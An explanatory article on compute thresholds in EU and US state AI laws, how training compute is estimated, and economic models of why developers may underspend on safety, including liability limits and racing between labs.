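# Compute thresholds in AI law and developers' spending on safety

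## Training compute, legal thresholds and the decision to stop

A compute threshold in an artificial intelligence (AI) law is the number of calculations a developer can use to train a model before taking on legal duties, such as publishing a safety plan or reporting serious accidents. By December 2026, the European Union and three US states (California, New York and Illinois) had adopted such laws, with thresholds ranging from 10^23 to 10^26 calculations.

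Such laws are partly motivated by a worry that developers, left to themselves, will take too little care. One of the opening findings in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, is that collective safety will depend partly on developers taking care in proportion to the foreseeable risks. A threshold serves that aim only indirectly. It selects models by their training compute, and the safety spending that follows depends on what the duties are and how developers respond to them. It is far from obvious that this spending will match the level that would be best for society, which a developer would not choose by itself.

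### What the laws count

A language model is a very large mathematical function, and its parameters are the numbers in it that can be adjusted. To train the model, a developer feeds it text in small pieces called tokens, each about the size of a short word, and repeatedly adjusts the parameters so that the model predicts the next token better. Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition. A single multiplication or addition of numbers with a fractional part is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and training compute is the total number of FLOPs used to train a model.

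A developer can estimate the total from two quantities. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, a study of how performance improves with size, puts the cost at about six operations per parameter per training token, so *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) yields the rule of thumb

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

where *C* is training compute, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), explains where the six comes from. When the model makes a prediction, each token takes part in one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, which makes two operations. Working backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change costs about twice as much again, which makes four more. The estimate ignores attention, the part of the calculation that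 relates tokens to one another, because it typically took less than 10% of the total in the models that the paper analyzed.

The factor of six assumes that every parameter is used for every token. T5-Small, an older model with 60 million parameters, uses only half of them for each token, so the GPT-3 paper multiplies by three instead. For a trillion training tokens, that gives 3 × 60 million × 1 trillion = 1.8 × 10^20 FLOP.

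Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, is a convenient larger case. It has 405 billion parameters, all of them active on every token, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

$$6 \times (4.05 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.56 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3.8 \times 10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}$$

That is almost four times the EU's upper threshold of 10^25 and a bit over a third of the 10^26 that the American states use. By the same formula, a model with only one billion parameters would need about 17 trillion tokens to reach the EU's lower threshold of 10^23.

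All of these figures are total numbers of operations, which are easy to confuse with operations per second (FLOP/s), the rate engineers use for chips and data centers. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law review article, compares the amount of compute to the distance a car has traveled. FLOP/s would then correspond to the car's speed. A data center sustaining 5 × 10^18 FLOP/s would need about 88 days to train Llama 3.1 405B. A data center half as fast would need about 176 days but use the same amount of training compute, so a developer cannot get under a threshold by training more slowly.

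Even specialists confuse total operations with operations per second. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of frontier AI laws, expands FLOPs as operations "per second" when describing the state thresholds, which are totals. The abbreviation is ambiguous, and some bills have used both units. California's SB 1047, a failed predecessor of SB 53, set thresholds of 10^26 operations for models and 10^20 operations per second for computing clusters, according to the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). A cluster running constantly at 10^20 operations per second would perform 10^26 operations in just under twelve days.

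The laws also differ on which calculations count toward the total. Many published estimates cover only the final run of initial training, while the total under SB 53 also includes any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer.

### Where a developer stops spending

Safety investment is what a developer spends on testing, safeguards, security and delay to make harm less likely. Delay counts because each month spent testing a finished model is a month without sales. A developer has selfish reasons to pay for some of this, since a bad accident would drive away customers and bring lawsuits. But much of the damage could be external harm, meaning harm that falls on people other than the developer. SB 53 covers risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident, and the developer's own losses might be a small part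 of a disaster on that scale.

A delivery firm faces the same problem when it decides how often to inspect the brakes on its vans. Suppose an inspection costs $100 and each extra one in a year prevents less damage than the one before. The figures below are invented and show average savings per van. "Other people" means pedestrians and drivers whom the firm would never fully compensate.

| Inspection in the year | Saves the firm | Saves other people | Saves everyone together |
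|---|---|---|---|
| First | $180 | $360 | $540 |
| Second | $110 | $220 | $330 |
| Third | $60 | $120 | $180 |
| Fourth | $35 | $70 | $105 |
| Fifth | $20 | $40 | $60 |

A firm that considers only its own costs and savings buys two inspections, because a third would cost it $100 and save it $60. For society as a whole, the third inspection is well worth its cost and the fourth is barely worth it. By stopping at two, the firm avoids spending $200 that would have prevented $285 of damage.

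The private stopping point is the level of safety investment at which one more dollar saves the developer less than a dollar. The efficient stopping point is defined the same way, but counts savings to all of society. In the example, the private stopping point is two inspections and the efficient one is four. A firm can stop at two even if it is careful and knows every number in the table, because it pays the whole cost of each inspection and receives only a third of the benefit.

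Some accidents still happen at the efficient point. A fifth inspection would cost $100 and prevent only $60 of harm, and the money would do more good elsewhere. A rule that required the fifth inspection would therefore be too strict.

For vans, requiring four inspections looks like an easy remedy. An AI regulator has no comparable table to work from, because the harms that matter most are rare or have never happened. The right amount of spending also presumably differs a great deal between a small model and a very large one.

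### The size of the model is a choice too

A developer decides how many parameters a model will have and roughly how many tokens to train it on. These choices determine the training compute, so the developer can know before training begins whether the model will cross a threshold. EU law relies on this by requiring developers to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of reasonably foreseeing that a model will reach 10^25 FLOP.

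Under a law with a threshold of 10^26 operations, a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would become a covered model, meaning one to which the law's duties apply, at about 41 trillion training tokens. If the developer stops at 40 trillion, the total is 9.7 × 10^25 operations and the duties don't apply, but the model performs slightly worse than it would have with the extra training. Whether stopping early is worthwhile depends on how much the duties would have cost the developer.

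A threshold can therefore affect two decisions at once. It may increase safety investment in models above the threshold, as intended, but it may also lead a developer to train a smaller model than it had planned. Training a smaller model could reduce harm if that model is less capable of doing damage, or increase harm if it falls just under the threshold, is nearly as dangerous and gets less testing. This second effect, which is absent from the van example, is a large part of what makes compute thresholds hard to judge.

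### The thresholds as of December 2026

In the EU, a model counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Specialized models, such as those for weather forecasting, are not included even above that threshold (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, 2025). The 10^23 figure comes from European Commission guidelines, which are not binding but show how the Commission intends to enforce the law (Freshfields, *EU AI Act unpacked #27*). The AI Act itself sets a higher threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Above it, the law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", roughly the potential for large-scale harm, though the developer can try to rebut this with evidence.

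Both EU thresholds were still in force in late 2026. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged an update to the 10^25 threshold and that the Commission had not committed to one. Amendments to the Act took effect on July 27, but according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, they did not suspend or defer the duties on general-purpose models. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission's power to fine developers began on August 2.

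The three American state laws share a compute threshold of 10^26 operations and a revenue threshold of $500 million a year. In California and Illinois, every developer above the compute threshold has some duties, and those also above the revenue threshold have additional ones. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, known as SB 315, follows California's definitions almost word for word. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was amended in March 2026 to use the same two numbers, according to Rijo's *Explaining frontier model* (2026).

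| Rule | Number (FLOP) | Second criterion | Status | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: general-purpose model | 10^23 | Generates language, or images or video from text; not specialized | In force; the number is in non-binding guidelines | August 2, 2025; fines possible from August 2, 2026 |
| EU AI Act: presumed systemic risk | 10^25 | The Commission can also designate models below the line | In force | August 2, 2025; fines possible from August 2, 2026 |
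| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | A lower line, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025 | Signed October 30, 2023 |
| California SB 1047 | 10^26 | Training cost above $100 million | The governor vetoed it in September 2024 | Never took effect |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million, for the additional duties | In force | January 1, 2026 |
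| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million | Enacted, not yet in effect | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million, for the additional duties | Enacted, not yet in effect | January 1, 2027; safety framework and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| US Executive Order 14409 | None | The director of the National Security Agency decides, using classified tests of hacking ability | In force; participation is voluntary | Signed June 2, 2026 |

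Developers of models that were on the EU market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply. The Illinois dates come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

### From a reporting trigger to state law

The first compute threshold to take effect anywhere was in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. Companies that crossed it had to report to the federal government but did not have to make their models safer. The EU adopted its own, lower threshold in June 2024. In California, State Senator Scott Wiener had introduced SB 1047, which used the federal threshold but attached far heavier duties, including a requirement that developers be able to shut a model down completely. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024, and much of his stated reason was the threshold. He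 argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might turn out to be just as dangerous, and that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. The federal threshold ended four months later, when President Trump took office and rescinded Biden's order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

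Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. It kept the 10^26 threshold but replaced the training-cost test with a revenue test. One sentence in the findings addresses the objection about smaller models, acknowledging that they may pose catastrophic risks in the future and that further legislation may then be necessary. The főmain change was to the duties, which became lighter and centered on disclosure. New York followed in December 2025 and Illinois in July 2026. At the federal level, by contrast, Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), contains no compute threshold and rules out mandatory licensing. The voluntary testing framework it called for was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.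 Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported in late November that the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would bring back the 10^26 threshold at the federal level, but it has not passed. CSIS reads the state record as a sorting process in which the most demanding bills failed and those that mirrored industry practice became law. If that is right, the surviving laws may have little effect on spending by developers that already followed the practice, and any effect would have to come mostly from those that did not.

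## Estimating how far private safety spending falls short

How much a threshold law can add depends on how far short developers' safety spending would fall without one. A regulator can estimate the shortfall with a small model that uses a few numbers, instead of a table like the one for the delivery vans. The model at least shows which numbers matter.

### One developer and one possible disaster

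Suppose that a newly trained AI model could cause one disaster, doing *H* dollars of harm. If the developer spends nothing on safety, the probability of the disaster is *p*₀. After a safety investment of *s* dollars, it is

$$p(s) = p_0\,e^{-ks}$$

The number *k* measures how well the spending reduces risk. At *k* = 0.05 per $1 million, the first million removes about 5% of the risk and the second removes about 5% of what remains, so every $14 million halves the remaining risk.

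The developer bears a share *φ* (phi) of the harm, through lost sales, damages and the like. The rest is external harm. The developer's own total cost is therefore

$$s + \varphi\,p_0 H e^{-ks}$$

One more dollar of *s* lowers the second term by *k* times its current size. The developer stops when that saving has fallen to exactly one dollar, and solving for *s* gives the private stopping point:

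$$s_{\text{private}} = \frac{\ln(k\,p_0\,\varphi H)}{k}$$

Society bears all of the harm, so its calculation is the same with *φ* set to 1:

$$s_{\text{efficient}} = \frac{\ln(k\,p_0 H)}{k}$$

Subtracting the first from the second leaves

$$\text{gap} = \frac{\ln(1/\varphi)}{k}$$

Suppose *H* = $100 billion, *p*₀ = 1%, *k* = 0.05 per $1 million and *φ* = 0.1. These numbers are illustrative and don't describe any real developer. Before any safety spending, the expected harm is 1% of $100 billion, or $1 billion, and the developer's share is $100 million.

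| | Private stopping point | Efficient stopping point |
|---|---|---|
| Safety investment | $32 million | $78 million |
| Remaining probability of disaster | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| Remaining expected harm | $200 million | $20 million |
| Total social cost (the two dollar figures added) | $232 million | $98 million |

The developer in this example has spent $32 million on safety and removed four fifths of the risk. But another $46 million would have prevented $180 million of expected harm, so stopping early costs society a net amount of about $134 million in expectation.

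### What moves the estimate

The table below changes *φ* and *k* and leaves everything else alone. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Share borne, *φ* | Effectiveness, *k* | Developer stops at | Efficient level | Gap | Cost of the gap to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 64 | 78 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 51 | 78 | 28 | 32 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 32 | 78 | 46 | 134 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 18 | 78 | 60 | 320 |
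| 0.02 | 0.05 | 0 | 78 | 78 | 902 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 35 | 150 | 115 | 335 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 23 | 46 | 23 | 67 |

Each halving of *φ* adds $14 million to the gap, but the cost to society rises much faster. A developer that bears half of the harm spends close enough to the efficient amount that a law could do little good. At *φ* = 0.02, the developer's first dollar of safety spending saves it only a dollar, so it spends nothing. Below that, the gap formula no longer applies because spending can't be negative.

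The rows for *k* show that a developer's safety budget alone is not enough to judge how far its spending falls short. When *k* rises from 0.02 to 0.05, the developer spends almost the same amount, but the efficient level falls by half. A budget of about $30 million therefore leaves a gap of $115 million at the lower value of *k* and $46 million at the higher one.

The gap does not depend on *H* or *p*₀. If the harm doubles and the developer's share stays the same, both stopping points rise by $14 million, so the gap does not change. This would let a regulator estimate the shortfall without knowing how bad the disaster might be. But the result depends on the exponential curve, under which each additional $46 million cuts the risk tenfold. That is hard to believe once the risk is already tiny.

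In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) assumes a different curve, in which the cost of accidents falls as a power of the amount of safety training data, the pattern machine learning researchers find for other kinds of error. If risk halves each time spending doubles, efficient spending is a multiple of private spending rather than a fixed amount above it. At *φ* = 0.1 the multiple is the square root of 10, or about 3.2, and the gap in dollars grows with the size of the harm.

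The value of *k* is probably the weakest number in the example. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the value that people place on their own lives, which implies that a person would pay about $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death. In most of the paper's scenarios, this justifies spending at least 1% of GDP every year on reducing AI risk, or roughly $300 billion for the United States. The exponential model's efficient level is only $216 million, even with *H* raised to $100 trillion. Jones is budgeting for a whole society over many years, which explains some of the difference, but most of it must come from *k*, which makes safety very cheap at 0.05 per $1 million.

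The same point applies to a developer's decision about delay. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models competing AI companies in which each month of safety research multiplies the later danger by about 0.92. Gan fits this rate to a forecasting group's judgment about how much regulation would help, so it isn't a measurement. Suppose a month's delay costs the developer $100 million in profit. With $1 billion of expected harm at stake, the first month would prevent about $82 million of it, so the delay wouldn't be worth its cost even to society. With *H* at $1 trillion instead, society would want about 25 months of delay, but a developer with only $10 billion of its own to lose would still want none.

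### Why the developer's share is small

Liability law is supposed to deal with external harm by making the developer pay the victims. In principle, it could raise *φ* to 1 and close the gap by itself.

A firm cannot pay more in damages than it has, so the threat of liability may not lead it to spend enough on safety. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986), a standard work in the economics of law, gives the example of a person with $30,000, who treats an accident that creates $100,000 of liability the same as one that creates $30,000, since either takes everything. People and firms in this position engage in risky activities too often and take too little care when they do. For example, an electric utility with $100 million of assets may build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, and may then spend too little on making it safe.

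In Shavell's model, a firm chooses the level of care that minimizes the cost of care plus the probability of an accident times what the firm can lose. For a firm that cares only about average outcomes, that loss is the smaller of the harm and its assets. A developer with $10 billion of assets facing a $100 billion disaster therefore has *φ* = 0.1. If the possible disaster grows to $1 trillion, *φ* falls to 0.01, and the developer still spends $32 million because it still has only $10 billion to lose. But the efficient level rises to $124 million, and the cost of the gap rises from $134 million to about $1.9 billion. Larger possible harms make the shortfall worse, even though *H* does not appear in the formula. A developer with less than $2 billion to lose would spend nothing. Shavell proves more generally that care is zero when assets are low enough and then rises with them.

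These results are for strict liability, under which whoever causes the harm pays. Under a negligence rule, the injurer pays only if it took less than due care. Shavell shows that this gives a stronger incentive, since a firm that meets the standard escapes liability entirely. Suppose a court sets due care at the efficient $78 million. A developer with $10 billion at stake can comply for $78 million, or it can spend $32 million and accept a 0.2% chance of losing everything, which costs it $20 million on average and brings the total to $52 million. It will therefore choose to be negligent. Complying becomes the cheaper option once a developer has about $37 billion of assets. A firm of that size would spend the full $78 million under negligence but only $58 million under strict liability. A negligence rule therefore does most to raise safety spending among large developers, and only if the court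 knows the efficient level, which is uncertain.

Insurance does not fix this problem with strict liability either. If the person with $30,000 buys full cover for a $100,000 accident, 70% of the premium pays for losses they would never have borne. A firm won't buy such a policy unless it strongly dislikes risk. A firm that does buy one will take efficient care if the insurer can observe its precautions and price them. If the insurer can't, cover may weaken the firm's incentive to take care. Shavell's example is a utility whose insurer cannot tell how well it trains its operators. Much AI safety work looks closer to training operators than to installing a valve, which an insurer can easily check. Shavell (2005) examines another remedy, requiring a minimum level of assets before anyone may take up the activity.

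Finally, *φ* can be small because victims may never learn which model was involved. A criminal who used an AI model to plan an attack may leave no record of it, or may have used several models. If a developer has $20 billion to lose but courts would trace the harm to it only half of the time, its expected loss is $10 billion and *φ* is again 0.1. Limited assets and poor tracing are separate problems, so fixing one would not fix the other.

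### What pushes the other way

Reputation and customers' demand for safety also raise *φ*, but within the same limit, because a firm has no further reputation to lose if damages alone would bankrupt it.

Tsoy's model shows how customers' demand for safety can give a developer a reason to invest in it, even if the developer's own reputation isn't at risk. Several businesses, such as travel agencies, build chatbots on one developer's model. When a chatbot gives a traveler bad legal advice, the agency takes the blame. A safer model is therefore worth more to the agencies, and the developer can charge a higher fee for it. Competition among the agencies generally makes them invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. The developer may still invest too little, because bargaining over the fee leaves it with only part of the value it creates. Tsoy's model covers only everyday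 errors, not catastrophes. This matters because an agency can notice that its chatbot gives bad advice, but has no similar way to notice that a model would help somebody build a weapon, and would bear hardly any of the harm if it did. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank's study of how AI firms might become profitable, likewise allows that their business models could either increase or reduce demand for safety and security.

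Staff can also press a developer to spend more on safety, since experienced researchers are hard to replace and can resign in public. If the prospect of departures increased a developer's potential loss from $10 billion to $15 billion, it would spend $40 million instead of $32 million, which would still leave most of the gap. This pressure can also fail. In May 2024, the two leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on the safety of very advanced AI, resigned, and OpenAI then disbanded the team. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) cites the episode as evidence of speed taking priority over safety.

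The most serious challenge to the basic model is that a developer, besides ignoring part of the harm its product does, also ignores part of the good, because customers usually value a product at more than they pay for it. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies a single firm that can release a model now or spend a period testing it first. The firm's timing is efficient only when the ratio of the harm it ignores to its liability equals the ratio of the customer benefit it ignores to its profit.

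The running example can take this in. Suppose that all of the safety investment is delay, and that each dollar of profit the developer gives up also costs customers *c* dollars of benefit. The gap becomes

$$\text{gap} = \frac{\ln(1/\varphi) - \ln(1+c)}{k}$$

With *φ* = 0.1 and *c* = 1, the efficient level falls from $78 million to $64 million and the gap from $46 million to $32 million. The gap disappears at *c* = 9, and above that the developer is too cautious. A ninefold ratio of customer benefit to profit seems high but not absurd for a useful technology. The correction applies only to delay, though, and not to measures such as paying people to look for dangerous abilities during training, which take nothing away from customers.

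Delay has a further value that the basic model leaves out, which is that a developer learns while it waits. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, separate learning by waiting from learning by scaling up. Scaling up also reveals what a technology does, but in their model nobody can undo it. A developer therefore has a reason of its own to hold back, because it can still stop if bad news arrives. But it feels the harms less than society does, or the gains more, and so the same news can leave it willing to continue when society would prefer it to stop. (The policy that they derive is a cap on how fast the technology may grow, revised as evidence comes in.)

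### A race that danger does not slow

So far the developer has had no rivals. Tan's model has two competing players. To isolate the effect of competition, it removes the usual externality by having each player fully count its own losses from a catastrophe.

Both players are developing artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to do any intellectual work that people can. The first to deploy pays an investment cost *I*. With probability *π* the system is safe and worth *V*, of which the player that came second gets a share *S*. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each player *D*, whoever caused it. As in the running example, risk decays exponentially: the chance of catastrophe, 1 − *π*, shrinks with the time spent on safety research. The payoffs are

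$$\text{first} = (1-S)\pi V - (1-\pi)D - I$$

$$\text{second} = S\pi V - (1-\pi)D$$

A player would rather be first than second once the upper line exceeds the lower. The catastrophe term is the same in both lines and cancels, which leaves the preemption threshold, the value of *V* at which it pays to beat the rival:

$$V_P = \frac{I}{(1-2S)\,\pi}$$

Being first is worthwhile in itself only when the upper line is above zero. Here nothing cancels, and Tan calls the result the survival threshold:

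$$V_S = \frac{I + (1-\pi)D}{(1-S)\,\pi}$$

If the winner takes everything, *S* is zero and the difference between them is

$$V_S - V_P = \frac{(1-\pi)D}{\pi}$$

For values of *V* between the two thresholds, a player deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so. Tan calls this range the "suicide region", and it widens as the catastrophe gets worse. (Tan reverses the terms in the formula for the width, which gives its derivative the wrong sign, but the conclusion holds.) A planner who cared about both players would count *D* twice and wait even longer.

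Suppose, for illustration, that the investment is $10 billion, the chance of safety is 80%, and the winner takes everything.

| Cost of catastrophe to each player | Preemption threshold | Survival threshold | Planner's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $12.5 billion | $37.5 billion | $62.5 billion |
| $1 trillion | $12.5 billion | $262.5 billion | $512.5 billion |

In the first row, if the system is worth $20 billion, a player who deploys first has an expected loss of $14 billion (a gain of $16 billion, minus $20 billion in expected catastrophe losses and the $10 billion investment). The player still deploys, because coming second brings an expected loss of $20 billion.

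If neither player deploys, both get zero, which is better than either loss. The cancellation therefore depends on each player believing that the other is about to deploy anyway, so that its own restraint would prevent nothing. Tan accepts this and treats the rival's acceleration as the default once a race is under way. Tan contrasts the result with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the players choose before the race starts and a bad enough catastrophe makes cooperation stable.

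Adding more players leaves the cancellation intact, but the assumption that the winner takes all matters much more. In the first row of the table, giving the second player 40% of the value would raise the preemption threshold to the planner's level, and at an equal split nobody would have a reason to rush. Today's AI market is far from winner-takes-all, since several companies sell models of similar ability, but Tan's argument concerns a future system that would give its owner a decisive advantage.

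The preemption threshold also depends on whether a player considers both systems equally safe. If it thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 75%, the threshold in the first row falls from $12.5 billion to $6.25 billion, because being first now also prevents a more dangerous deployment. In that case, the worse the potential catastrophe, the more reason the player has to deploy early. The model also lets players improve safety only by waiting, while they learn at a fixed rate, so it explains early deployment but not how much a racing developer would spend on testing and safeguards.

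Liability also works differently here, because a charge that only the deploying player pays does not cancel out. Tan shows that a charge of 2*D* raises the preemption threshold to the planner's level, but concedes that no company or state could post that sum for a truly global catastrophe, which is the same problem Shavell raised.

### Races that danger can slow

Competing developers sometimes take a shared danger into account. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can see each other's progress and change speed at any moment. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and society's preparations, rises at a constant rate *g*, which is slower than the firms' top speed of 1. Whenever the leading firm's ability is above the threshold, there is some chance per unit of time (the hazard) of a disaster that ends both firms' profits.

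The leader then faces an optimal stopping problem, a choice of when to quit an activity whose risk is growing. If its rival will cooperate after catching up, the leader does best to race to the threshold or some distance above it, then pause until either safety or the rival catches up. The leader never pauses if the threshold is too far behind it.

Whether the two firms race depends on how the hazard from racing compares with two cutoffs. Let *α* be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit and *β* the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), both firms race. If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, racing is no longer stable and both keep pace with safety. Between the cutoffs, either pattern can persist. With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = ½, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with a hazard of 0.9, in which a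 leader facing a rival that will always race earns 0.3448 by racing at once and 0.3396 by slowing down for a while first. That difference of about 1.5% is enough to keep the race going, even though both firms would earn more if both slowed down.

This contradicts Tan's claim that the scale of the danger never deters, because the two models differ in what each firm expects of its rival. In Tan's model a firm gains nothing from restraint, while in Fudenberg and Koh's its rival may show restraint in return. The second assumption seems more realistic for ordinary product releases, which happen every few months and which competitors watch closely. It becomes less realistic as developers keep more of their best models to themselves. When Fudenberg and Koh's model includes a fixed delay before each firm's progress becomes visible, a cheater can build up a lead before anyone reacts, and at middling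 levels of danger cooperation survives only if the delay is short enough.

Choi and colleagues also find that enough danger stops a race, but through a different mechanism. In their two-firm model, a moderate risk that the technology is unsafe leads to premature release. At a higher risk, there can be too little early release, because each firm wants the other to release first and reveal the dangers. At a still higher risk, neither firm releases early, which is also what they would choose if they acted together.

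There is a little evidence on how people behave in such games. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players' unsafe choices depended on what their opponent did and on whether they were behind. This is consistent with the idea that expectations about rivals matter, but the findings came from exploratory analyses, and the risk in the game fell only on the player who took it.

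Competition between more firms also favors speed over safety in a model by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026). In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, firms divide scarce resources between the two, and splitting the industry into more firms shifts its total resources toward speed. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though reaching the goal has negative expected value. The financial stakes of slowing down are already large. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate that the developer Anthropic entered agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many with commitments lasting years.

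Gan's model gives the most direct way to add competition to the running example. Gan asks how much danger a month of delay must remove before a lab will accept it. With three labs, each requires 33 times as much as it would under a common rule binding all three. This is the product of a factor of 3, because each lab counts only its own third of the danger it adds, and a factor of 11, because a month's head start is worth 11 times as much to one lab as to the three together. Most of the market position one lab gains is lost by the others. In Gan's baseline, racing labs get through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe, while labs under the common rule take 69 months with a 6% chance. A voluntary accord that six AI and chip companies signed at the White House in September 2026 commits them to safety controls and audits but does not limit speed,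 so in the model it does not slow the race.

In the running example, let *m* be what a dollar of safety investment costs the developer once it counts the ground lost to rivals. That loss is a rival's gain, so society's cost is still one dollar, and the gap becomes

$$\text{gap} = \frac{\ln(m/\varphi)}{k}$$

At *m* = 2, the developer's spending falls from $32 million to $18 million and the gap grows to $60 million. At *m* = 5 or more, it spends nothing and the gap is the full $78 million. Gan's factor of 11 is well above 5, but it is not an estimate of how strong competition really is, because Gan assumed that racing labs put half of their computing power into research and then chose the strength of competition that would produce this. Some safety work, such as testing that runs alongside training, causes no delay and has an *m* close to 1, so a developer under competitive pressure would probably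 cut delays long before it cut such testing.

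## Choosing duties that raise safety spending

A regulator who has estimated the shortfall still has to decide what developers above the compute threshold must do. Nearly every duty costs the developer something, but a cost alone does not make it spend more on safety. Suppose a law makes a developer publish documents that cost $2 million to prepare. The developer pays the $2 million whether it spends nothing on safety or $100 million, so the duty does not change how much it saves by spending another dollar on safety. The developer in the running example would still spend $32 million on safety.

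To change the point at which a developer stops spending on safety, a duty has to raise the developer's share of the harm (*φ*), make safety work cheaper, or require more spending than the developer would have chosen.

### Duties that inform other people

Disclosure can raise safety spending only by raising *φ*, and only if somebody reacts to what the developer publishes. For instance, customers might switch to a safer rival, or a plaintiff might quote the developer's safety plan in court. If such reactions raise *φ* by 20%, spending rises by ln(1.2)/*k*, or about $3.6 million. Closing the $46 million gap would require a tenfold increase in *φ*.

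The main argument for starting with disclosure is that regulators can't set a sensible minimum without knowing what developers already do. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think tank's comparison of the state laws, calls mandated transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. That reasoning seems fair but incomplete.

Incident reporting, which applies once something has gone wrong, can raise *φ* by making harm easier to trace. For example, a developer with $20 billion to lose might face a possible $100 billion disaster that courts would trace to it half of the time. If incident reports raised that to three quarters, *φ* would go from 0.1 to 0.15 and safety spending from $32 million to $40 million. But the duty also slightly discourages developers from looking for trouble, since a developer that monitors its models closely will find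 more incidents to report. One that never looks won't trigger the reporting deadline in either California or New York. California's 15-day deadline runs from when the developer discovers an incident. New York's 72-hour deadline, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, can start earlier, when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred.

An independent audit is a more credible form of disclosure, but it has the same limits as other disclosure if a bad result has no consequences. Audits matter more when the law also requires a certain level of safety work, because someone then has to check that developers really did the work.

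### Duties that set a level

Suppose the law requires $78 million of safety investment, the efficient level in the running example. The developer has to spend an extra $46 million, and its own expected losses fall from $20 million to $2 million, so complying leaves it $28 million worse off. It will comply only if it expects breaking the rule to cost more than that. If an auditor would catch a breach half the time, the penalty has to exceed $56 million.

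Requiring approval before release works like a minimum requirement with a very large penalty, because a developer that fails to get approval loses everything the release would have earned. With $500 million of profit at stake, it would do almost anything the regulator asked, even if the regulator asked for far too much. Review also takes time, and delay hurts customers as well as the developer. And a decision at release can't prevent harm that a model does during training or testing.

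Liability works on *φ* directly, but only as far as the developer's assets and the courts' ability to trace harm allow.

### Why one minimum fits one size of model

A flat minimum is one required level of safety investment for every covered model, whatever its size. Suppose that expected harm before any safety spending grows as training compute to the power *a*. The efficient level then rises by

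$$\frac{a\,\ln(10)}{k}$$

for each tenfold increase in compute. With *a* = 1 and *k* = 0.05 per $1 million, that is $46 million. The table below applies a flat minimum of $78 million to every model above 10^26 FLOP and keeps *φ* at 0.1. Amounts are in millions of dollars, and the last column gives the cost to society of whatever shortfall remains.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Developer would stop at | Efficient level | Spending under the rule | Cost of the remaining shortfall |
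|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 0 | 32 | 0 | 48 |
| 5 × 10^25 | 18 | 64 | 18 | 134 |
| Just above 10^26 | 32 | 78 | 78 | 0 |
| 3 × 10^26 | 54 | 100 | 78 | 18 |
| 10^27 | 78 | 124 | 78 | 134 |

The rule requires exactly the right spending for a model just above the threshold. At 10^27 FLOP it has no effect, because the developer has enough of its own money at risk that it would spend $78 million anyway, and the full $46 million gap remains. The rule doesn't narrow the gap for models below the threshold either.

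A flat minimum fits worse the larger *a* is, and *a* is at least as hard to estimate as *k*. At *a* = 0.5, the efficient level rises by only $23 million for each tenfold increase in compute, so one minimum fits a wide range of models fairly well. At *a* = 2, the efficient level rises by $92 million.

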